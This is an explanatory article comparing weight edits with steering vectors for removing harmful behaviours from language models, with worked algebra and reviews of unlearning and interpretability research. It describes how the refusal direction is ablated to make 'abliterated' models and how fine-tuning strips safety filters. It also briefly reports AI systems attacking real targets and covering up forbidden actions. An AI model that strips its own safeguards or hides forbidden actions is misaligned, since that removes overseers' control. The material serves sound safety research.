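# Removing harmful mechanisms from a trained model, compared with steering vectors

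## What it means to remove a mechanism from a model

A large language model is a program that computes, for every word or word-fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next in a given text. To train one, developers start with billions of arbitrary numbers and adjust them using a vast body of text until the predictions are good. They then train the model further to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour as code, a programmer can't delete a line to stop the model from reciting private data or misbehaving whenever a certain phrase appears.

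Removing a mechanism means finding the part of a model's computation that produces a harmful behaviour and permanently cutting it out. This is more ambitious than the two alternatives. The developer can train the model further, with no guarantee that the behaviour will stop, or use steering, which leaves the model as it is and corrects its internal activity every time it runs. Whether removal is possible, and how anyone would know it had worked, depends on how these models compute.

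### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A weight edit changes a model's weights, while steering changes its activations. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. They are the same for every user and every prompt, and a developer who releases a model for download includes them in the file. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while processing a particular input.

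Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running total at each token position, called the residual stream, as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream does no processing itself. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

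Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work side by side and carry information from one token's stream to another's. The second block, the MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works on one token position at a time. Both blocks "read" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and both "write" by multiplying their result by another matrix and adding the product back. Leaving out a rescaling step before each read, one layer does this to the stream x at a given position:

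x ← x + Attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

Because layers only add to the residual stream, what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what is already there. The additive structure should help with removal, because a sum can be separated into its terms. But several components in different layers can write the same information, so deleting one may leave much of it in place.

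### Neurons, ablation and a measure of damage

The MLP block breaks down further, into neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the word for each single value that comes out of the block's non-linear step, and in a simple MLP with n neurons the whole block can be written as

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ, where aⱼ = g(x · kⱼ)

Here kⱼ is a fixed pattern for neuron j. The product x · kⱼ measures how well the current stream matches that pattern, and g is a simple function that passes strong matches and suppresses weak ones. The result, aⱼ, is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of wⱼ the neuron adds to the stream. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) calls wⱼ the neuron's output vector. This vector is the same for every input, so only the amount added varies. Many recent models use a gated version, where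 the activation is the product of two values computed from the stream and may be negative. When it is negative, the neuron subtracts its vector.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The phrase is apt because both a neuron and a steering vector add a fixed direction to the residual stream, though a steering vector is added from outside the model, usually regardless of context.

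In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined a neuron in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the prediction towards the token "John", both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to make the model worse at hacking would also interfere with its Bible knowledge, which would be an off-target effect, a change to behaviour the intervention was not meant to touch. The deletion might not even make the model worse at hacking, since they also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

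Ablation, the basic tool for finding out what a component does, means switching the component off and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Mean ablation is often the fairer test, because the later layers were trained with the component always contributing something, and a sudden zero may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processed a text. The model's loss, the standard measure of error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons contribute little at any given moment, but they are not the same neurons each time, so the result doesn't show that nine-tenths of the model can be deleted.

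An ablation can be temporary or permanent. Zeroing neuron j while the model runs has the same effect on the output as overwriting wⱼ with zeros in the weight file. The permanent version is a simple weight edit.

Average loss is a coarse gauge of damage. Researchers often use KL divergence instead, which measures how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's. If the original model gives token t the probability P(t) and the altered model gives it Q(t), then

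KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Zero means the two are identical. Suppose the original model is split evenly between "yes" and "no". If an edit shifts it to 52% against 48%, the divergence is about 0.0008 (in natural logarithms). A shift to 90% against 10% gives about 0.51. The number depends on which texts the experimenter feeds in, so a low value on everyday prompts is no evidence about unusual ones.

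### One behaviour, changed in two ways

Needlessly long answers are a convenient example because they are harmless and easy to count. Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce them especially often.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used steering to shorten a model's reasoning. They took 50 mathematics problems and paired the model's own long solution to each with a short one by GPT-4o. In one pair, the solutions were 603 and 251 tokens long. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the residual stream at the final token in one chosen layer, and averaged the differences to get a single vector pointing from verbose to concise. While the model worked on new problems, they added a scaled copy of this vector to the stream at every token it generated. Solutions became up to 67.43% shorter with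 no loss of accuracy, in models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Adding the vector too strongly produces gibberish, so they derived a limit on its strength from a KL divergence budget of 0.001, roughly equivalent to the probability of a "yes" rather than a "no" moving from 50% to 52%.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) shortened models' answers by editing the weights. They also found a direction, by contrasting prompts that draw out long answers with prompts that ask for brief ones. They then changed the matrices that write into the residual stream so that these would write more strongly along the brevity direction, without adding anything at run time. They tuned the strength layer by layer to shorten answers while keeping KL divergence low. Applying full strength everywhere gave broken output. Across five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters,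 the mean answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Every test prompt ended with an instruction to be very brief, so the figure shows how much the edit strengthened a response the models already had, not whether their answers would be shorter without the instruction.

The two figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method works better. Neither method deleted whatever makes a model ramble. The steering vector counteracts it without changing the weights. The weight edit permanently strengthens a competing tendency, which shows that an edit can be permanent and still leave the original mechanism in place.

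### Why a developer might want removal

One reason to edit a model instead of steering it is convenience. A steering vector works only as long as some software keeps adding it. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes such software, a plug-in for the model-serving program vLLM that changes activations at chosen layers during generation. Adding the vector takes little computation, and *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) measured negligible slowdown from fixed vectors on models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. The harder part is making steering work with the serving software. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that fast serving systems typically assume a fixed sequence of computations. Changing activations midway breaks that assumption, although extra engineering can get round the problem. An edited model has the same shape as the original and runs on the same software, but the developer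 loses flexibility, because the edit applies to every user, while the plug-in can apply a different vector or strength to each request.

Anyone who copies a model's weights also copies the edit, even without knowing about it. The clearest demonstration comes from edits that do the opposite of what a safety team would want. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a label for models from which someone has removed the direction behind refusals. Some have millions of downloads.

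The third reason is the most important for safety and the least secure. Once other people hold the weights, whether through an open release or theft, they decide what software runs and can leave out a steering vector. A change in the weights is harder to remove, and it protects only to the extent that it is hard to reverse. How hard that is remains a serious question, because the same people can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Glass and colleagues note that with unrestricted access, targeted fine-tuning can trivially remove all of a model's safety filters.

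### Suppression, removal and three standards

Removing a mechanism means eliminating the machinery that produces a behaviour, whereas suppressing it keeps the behaviour from appearing but leaves the machinery in place. Steering is a form of suppression because it doesn't change the model's weights. A weight edit may either suppress or remove a mechanism, and the model's behaviour can look the same in both cases.

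Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, gave an early statement of the aim: a model that does badly at the unwanted behaviour and no worse at anything unrelated to it. The second half of that aim is a matter of off-target effects, and it applies to every intervention. For the first half there is no agreed test of success, and published work uses the word "removed" for quite different achievements. The yardstick from here on has three standards:

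- **(a)** The behaviour no longer appears on ordinary inputs.
- **(b)** Nobody can bring it out by rewording the input, or find it inside the model.
- **(c)** Under retraining, it returns no faster than in a model that never had it.

Standard (a) is the easy one to check. For long answers, it means running typical prompts and counting tokens. But suppression alone can easily satisfy it, as shown by work on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which a model could appear to have forgotten something on standard tests, but not when given altered questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered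 supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

Standard (b) also covers knowledge that an investigator can find even if the model never outputs it. Shone and Dunlap studied models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. Some of the models scored close to 25% on four-option questions, about what guessing would produce. The researchers then ignored the chosen letter and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work.

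(b) rests on a failed search, which may only mean that nobody looked in the right place. Retraining avoids some of this problem, because training will use leftover machinery whether or not anyone knows where it is. The comparison in (c) is essential because any capable model can learn to ramble, so the return of long answers after retraining does not by itself show that any machinery was left. But if the edited model started rambling again after fifty examples and a model that had always been terse needed five thousand, most of the machinery must have remained after the edit.

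A model that never had the behaviour is often unavailable, and training one for comparison is expensive. A 2024 test by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, described in the same Chinese report, doesn't need one. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have deleted, then asked about other deleted facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on those recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining could not have taught the models these answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

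Which standard a developer needs to meet depends on who will hold the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning may reasonably stop at (b), since its users can only send prompts. A developer who publishes the weights has to meet (c), because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model.

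## Finding the part responsible

Before deleting anything, a developer needs to find a unit of the model that produces the harmful behaviour and, ideally, does nothing else. Researchers have tried units ranging from a direction in the residual stream to a small piece of one weight matrix. Some take far more work to find than others, and only some correspond to particular weights.

### Directions

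A direction is the cheapest candidate. To find one, the developer uses the same subtraction that gave the steering vector for concise reasoning. It compares the residual stream x at one layer on two similar sets of prompts, only one of which brings out the behaviour:

d = mean(x on prompts with the behaviour) − mean(x on prompts without it)

In the best-known example, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* traced chat models' refusals of harmful requests to one direction in the residual stream.

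The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts also happen to be longer, or to mention chemistry more often, d will partly point towards length or chemistry. The developer can check for this by removing d from the activations and seeing what else changes. Even if d captures only the intended feature, identifying that feature in the activations doesn't reveal which weights create, use or transform it, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features*. Many heads and neurons may write along d, and the computation that determines when they do so may happen in an earlier layer.

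### Switching components off and swapping their activations

Researchers trace a direction to particular weights by intervening on one component at a time. The simplest method is ablation, which means switching off an attention head, measuring how far the harmful behaviour drops, and repeating this for every head in every layer. A large drop is ambiguous, because switching off a head that supplies basic grammatical information also reduces the harmful behaviour by making the model worse at everything.

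Activation patching is a more specific test. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ only in what is being studied, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes ACDC, a method that automates this as a search over the connections between components. Cutting a connection is more precise than removing a whole attention head, because it stops one component from influencing one other and leaves the first component's other effects intact.

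A widely used form of swapping is causal tracing, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt normally and record the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the token vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one token and one layer with its value from the normal run. Then let the remaining layers continue as usual.

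The score for that token and layer is the probability that comes back:

tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in this example. A large effect means the restored activations carry enough information about the Space Needle to recover the answer.

All these methods can miss the part responsible. If two heads do the same job, switching off either one may change nothing, because the other still does it. If two heads push the output in opposite directions, switching off both may also change nothing, and the researcher may wrongly dismiss the pair. Heads may also be the wrong unit to test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that attention computations in a small model typically ran across several heads. Deleting one head from such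 a model would remove part of several computations without fully removing any of them.

Researchers can also find a mechanism where none exists. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found by the standard analysis of the time that parts of its brain predicted the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which several popular methods, even causal ones, gave plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every finding against explicit alternatives. A developer planning a deletion can do this most easily by deleting randomly chosen components of the same size and confirming that the behaviour survives.

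### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Neurons are smaller units than heads and far more numerous, so ablating them one by one is slow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each neuron's activation changed slightly. Shone and Dunlap pick neurons by what the neurons appear to do. For each neuron, they collect the passages that activate it most strongly, an automatically written description, and a readout of what its output vector contributes. An AI agent or a simple similarity search then uses this information to choose the relevant neurons. Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

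Until recently, most researchers thought neurons were a poor unit for interpreting models, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes two attempts to interpret neurons in 2023. In one, on a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

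The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. On this view, the overlap between patterns does little harm because only a few concepts are relevant to any given text. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares superposition to compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from very few measurements when most of the signal is zero. If this explanation is right, deleting a neuron damages several unrelated concepts without eliminating any.

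Sparse autoencoders were the response. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, with almost every f equal to zero

Each dictionary entry d is called a "feature". To find the features behind a harmful behaviour, a researcher looks for those that are active when the behaviour occurs, reduces the activation of each one, and measures the effect.

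The labels on features can mislead. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread presents ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changes the model's answer when a researcher turns it down. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked connected with blue, but the texts that activated one of them most strongly weren't specifically about blue. The dictionary also loses information. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries for a single layer of GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after a tenth of its training.

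A more basic obstacle to removal is that the dictionary is in the second network, so the original model's weights contain no entry that a developer could delete. Turning a feature down while the model runs is steering. To make the change permanent, the developer still has to work out which weights produce the feature.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, starts from the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, published it in April 2026. It splits every weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

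W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, made by multiplying every entry of u by every entry of v. Applied to an input x, it gives u(v · x), so it measures how well x matches the pattern v and outputs u scaled by that amount, much as a neuron does. The last term, Δ, is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't account for. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent more mechanisms than a neuron-by-neuron description could.

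A matrix can be split this way in endlessly many ways, most of them meaningless. VPD trains the pieces to meet four requirements:

- **They sum to the original.** Including Δ in the sum guarantees this, and training keeps Δ small.
- **Any one input needs few of them.** An auxiliary network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token, and training penalises high totals.
- **The rest are removable in any combination.** The output should stay the same whichever of the unneeded pieces someone deletes, and however much of each.
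- **Each is simple.** Otherwise the whole model could count as one piece. Being rank-one helps, and a further penalty on pieces that many inputs need encourages training to split up those that do several jobs.

The third requirement distinguishes VPD from methods that delete all the unneeded pieces together. Suppose two pieces cancel each other out on some input. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so those methods would classify both as irrelevant. Deleting only one would change the output, so both count as needed under VPD's rule.

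Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces, so VPD samples them. Some samples are random, and the others come from an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging deletions allowed. The adversary multiplies each piece by a number m between the piece's importance score g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, one with importance 0.3 can shrink to 30% of its strength, and one with importance 0 can be removed entirely. At each step, the adversary makes the small changes to these numbers that would most increase the KL divergence from the original model. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importance scores to reduce the damage.

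Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. VPD split 24 matrices into about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 on average mattered at any one token. Many pieces had recognisable functions, and the researchers could edit part of the model's handling of emotion words by hand.

The robustness results are weaker. With random deletions of unneeded pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which is about where it had stood after 27% of its training. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed gave a loss of 2.94 to 3.02, equivalent to 8–12% of training. The damage from the adversary depended on how long it searched:

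| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even 0.83 is more than the shift from a 50/50 split to 90/10, which is about 0.51. Guessing evenly across the vocabulary of 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the output is far worse than guessing evenly. All of this damage came from deleting pieces that the decomposition had marked as unneeded.

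Anyone who deletes pieces relies on those marks, because a permanent deletion applies to every input, including the great majority where the piece supposedly doesn't matter. If the marks were fully reliable, a developer could predict the side effects by listing the inputs that need the piece, but the table shows that they aren't, at least for some combinations. The damage should be much smaller than the worst case, since a developer isn't an adversary and would usually delete only a few pieces, but it still has to be measured. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that perfect robustness may not be desirable, which leaves open how much would be enough.

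The pieces also vary from run to run. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared two decompositions of this model that started from different random numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the best matches averaged 0.48 for the directions that pieces write and 0.51 for those they read. The mismatch has several possible causes, but it makes it hard to treat any single piece as *the* mechanism.

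### Decomposing one mechanism, or a larger model

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute and is unnecessary for removing one behaviour. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted parameter decomposition searches only for the pieces of the model that process chosen inputs. During training, these pieces must reproduce the model's output on the target inputs by themselves, even when an adversary deletes any amount of everything else. The method also trains on ordinary text, where a large catch-all component stays switched on and handles whatever the pieces don't.

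The second stream, of ordinary text, was essential when the method was tested on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters (not counting its token vectors). The targets were the Python snippets "import numpy as", which the model completes with "np", and "import pandas as", which it completes with "pd". Without the second stream, the pieces reproduced both completions correctly, but deleting any of them caused heavy side effects elsewhere. This is because two short prompts exercise only a small part of what a weight matrix can do, which leaves the rest of each piece arbitrary. With the second stream, the method found 248 pieces, some of which were used for only one of the snippets. Deleting those pieces stopped that completion and changed the model's output on other text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01.

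As a further check, the researchers swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not optimised for this result, so it is good evidence that the pieces carry the associations.

Broader behaviours are harder to isolate. When the researchers targeted everything the four-layer model does with CSS, the language that styles web pages, they found 1,638 pieces. This took about 7% of the compute needed for the full decomposition. Many of the pieces were also used for other kinds of text, so the researchers could not delete them all and had to shortlist those rarely active elsewhere.

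Vigouroux and Sharkey call the Python snippets an easy target and warn that redundancy could hide mechanisms. If a model can produce the same behaviour in several ways, the decomposition can reproduce the output using one of them and leave the others in the catch-all. The behaviour could then remain even after a developer deleted every piece on the list.

Cao and colleagues used a different method to work with larger models. The method links each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations, and a piece counts as active only when its feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is a more direct signal than the model's final output many layers later. The researchers tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

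To test whether the pieces made sense, an AI judge read four texts that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, then tried to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On Gemma-2-2B, the judge succeeded 62% of the time with the new method's pieces and 20% with VPD's. So VPD, at least as run in this test, found nothing recognisable in a model about thirty times the size of the one it was built on. However, the new method drops VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and survive deletion in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects in tests. It therefore gives less assurance about what happens when someone deletes a piece.

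### Whether neurons are readable after all

In late 2026 two groups argued that much of this machinery is unnecessary because neurons themselves are mostly interpretable. Cammarata, of Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks it was misread. Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image model in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same training data, with architectural improvements that are now standard, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

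Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to have picked them up by association during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

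Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested whether short descriptions of neurons were useful for prediction. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge model given a neuron's description could distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the model's output.

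Shone and Dunlap, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They used the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to unrelated subjects but adds the same name in each case.

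Other researchers have questioned how far these findings extend. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that neurons strongly associated with one concept also respond to others, usually at different activation strengths. Goodfire's claims are mainly about strong activations, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objected that such results depend on the texts used, and noted that interpretability research began partly out of concern about unexpected behaviour in new situations.

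The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested Goodfire's claim that models need few neurons at a time. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure Tigges and colleagues had reported. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-mixture models. An investigator may therefore have far more neurons to examine in a larger model, even if it needs a smaller share of them.

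There is good evidence that strong activations are readable, at least for the models tested, but this doesn't show that neurons are suitable units to delete. A neuron that adds only one concept at a time may add different concepts at different times. Deleting it removes all of them, along with the weak activations that a short description leaves out. A fact also usually depends on many neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found that most of them represent concepts related to it. This finding helps an investigator who wants to know how the model recalls the fact, but it is discouraging for someone trying to delete the fact, because neurons that represent related concepts probably help with related facts as well.

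### Whether location predicts where to edit

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a model stores a fact didn't help them change it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Then they edited each fact at several different layers with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's designers had used causal tracing to pick its usual layer.

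Tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict whether editing that layer would work. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Some layers were better to edit than others, whichever fact was involved. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing facts, and the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

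They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. This fits how the residual stream works, since a strong enough addition at any layer can outweigh what is already there. But overriding information only suppresses it. They measured success by whether the probability of the target answer moved in the right direction, which corresponds to standard (a). The experiment shows that a developer can change an answer without knowing where the fact is, but not that the developer can eliminate the fact that way, because nobody checked whether the original was still in the model. The test was also coarse, comparing whole layers in two models, neither larger than 6 billion parameters.

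Later work has studied unlearning directly. *LACUNA* (2026) cites 2025 research in which success at unlearning had no causal connection with targeting the parameters that localisation methods pick out. In all such studies, nobody knows which parameters actually store the information, so agreement between two localisation methods doesn't show that either is correct. To avoid this problem, *LACUNA* chooses which parameters will store a piece of information, then trains the model on it. Researchers can then check whether a localisation method finds those parameters and whether an unlearning method changes them.

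How much other knowledge depends on the same weights may matter as much as where the target is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models whose internal representations overlap to different degrees, keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, the models with less overlap could forget the target with less damage to everything else. Even knowing exactly where a fact is stored would not help much if the same weights also stored things the developer wanted to keep.

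It may also be a mistake to look for a fact in one place. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that a model can store a fact and fail to produce it when the wording changes. They trained one model on facts in five different phrasings and another on the same facts as plain statements only. Both models then learned new facts, all as plain statements. They recalled the new facts almost equally well when asked in that form, but differed sharply when asked in others. The researchers could also enable or prevent recall of a fact the model had already learned by changing the activations just before the answer. An ablation that stops a model from giving an answer may therefore have disrupted retrieval. The developer would then conclude that the search had found the right part, while the knowledge remained in the model.

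### Anthropic's move away from complete explanation

A full account of a model's mechanisms would settle many of these questions, but the largest interpretability teams no longer put it first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

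Lindsey says that a complete account has proven difficult and that other work has become more urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people catch less by reading their output. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Finding the causes of such behaviour remains one of the team's priorities, but those investigations often depend on learning what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what in the context prompted it. Answering either question can explain an incident without identifying any weights to delete.

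## Steering vectors, and the same change written into the weights

Once a developer has a direction that tracks a harmful behaviour, they can use software to adjust the model's activations along that direction every time the model runs, or they can change the weights once. Both methods give exactly the same output for one common kind of steering, but no change to a weight matrix will reproduce the effect of another kind.

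### Adding a direction and removing one

Let h be the residual stream at one token position, and d a direction of length 1. The simplest form of steering adds a fixed amount of d:

h′ = h + a·d

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes away from the behaviour. Every token gets the same push, whatever h contains.

Directional ablation measures how much of d is present in h and takes away exactly that much:

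h′ = h − d(d · h)

The product d · h is a single number, the component of h along d. The subtraction sets this component to zero and leaves the part of h perpendicular to d unchanged.

To make the ablation permanent, the developer changes a matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

The row of numbers dᵀW gives the amount that each input to the matrix contributes along d. Glass and colleagues show in two lines why this edit and run-time ablation agree. If the matrix receives an input z, then

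h = Wz

h − d(d · h) = Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − d(dᵀW))z = W′z

The subtraction is the same linear operation for every z, so the developer can do it in advance. Directional ablation is best known for stopping chat models from refusing requests, but the algebra is the same for any behaviour that has a direction.

A stream with only two numbers is enough to see the difference between ablation and a fixed vector. Take d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If h = (2, 1), then d · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and ablation gives

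(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

For the weight version, suppose W was originally the identity matrix I. The edited matrix I − ddᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying it by (2, 1) also gives (0.8, −0.6).

Subtracting the fixed vector 2d would have given the same result for this input, but not for others. For h = (0, 1), the component along d is 0.8. Ablation removes it and gives (−0.48, 0.36). Subtracting 2d gives (−1.2, −0.6), whose component along d is −1.2, so it replaces a weak signal for the behaviour with a stronger signal against it.

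*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) raises this problem for social bias, which varies from one input to the next. Steering every input by the same amount may over-correct some and under-correct others. The paper's method multiplies each input's component along the bias direction by a coefficient and adds the result back. With a coefficient of −1, this is directional ablation at a single layer.

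### Every matrix that writes to the stream

The proof covers only what one matrix writes to the residual stream. The stream is the sum of what many matrices write, and editing one layer doesn't remove what earlier layers wrote.

Suppose the stream (2, 1) enters a layer, and the layer adds (1, 0), raising the stream's component along d from 2 to 2.6. If the developer edits only this layer's output matrix, the layer instead adds (0.64, −0.48), which contributes nothing along d, but the 2 from earlier layers remains. Run-time ablation after the unedited layer would have removed all 2.6.

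To match run-time ablation throughout the model, the developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream. Glass and colleagues list these as typically the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token), the output matrix of each attention block and the output matrix of each MLP block. If a block also adds a bias, a constant vector b that doesn't depend on the input, it needs the same treatment:

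b′ = b − d(d · b)

Every term in the sum then has a zero component along d, so the total does too at every depth, but missing a single matrix can put the direction back.

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) reports weight-editing experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose embedding matrix is also its output layer. Editing the embeddings can therefore, as a side effect, change how the model turns the final stream into next-token scores.

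The equivalence is also less tidy at partial strength. A developer who wants to weaken a behaviour can remove only a fraction a of what each matrix writes along d:

W′ = W − a·d(dᵀW)

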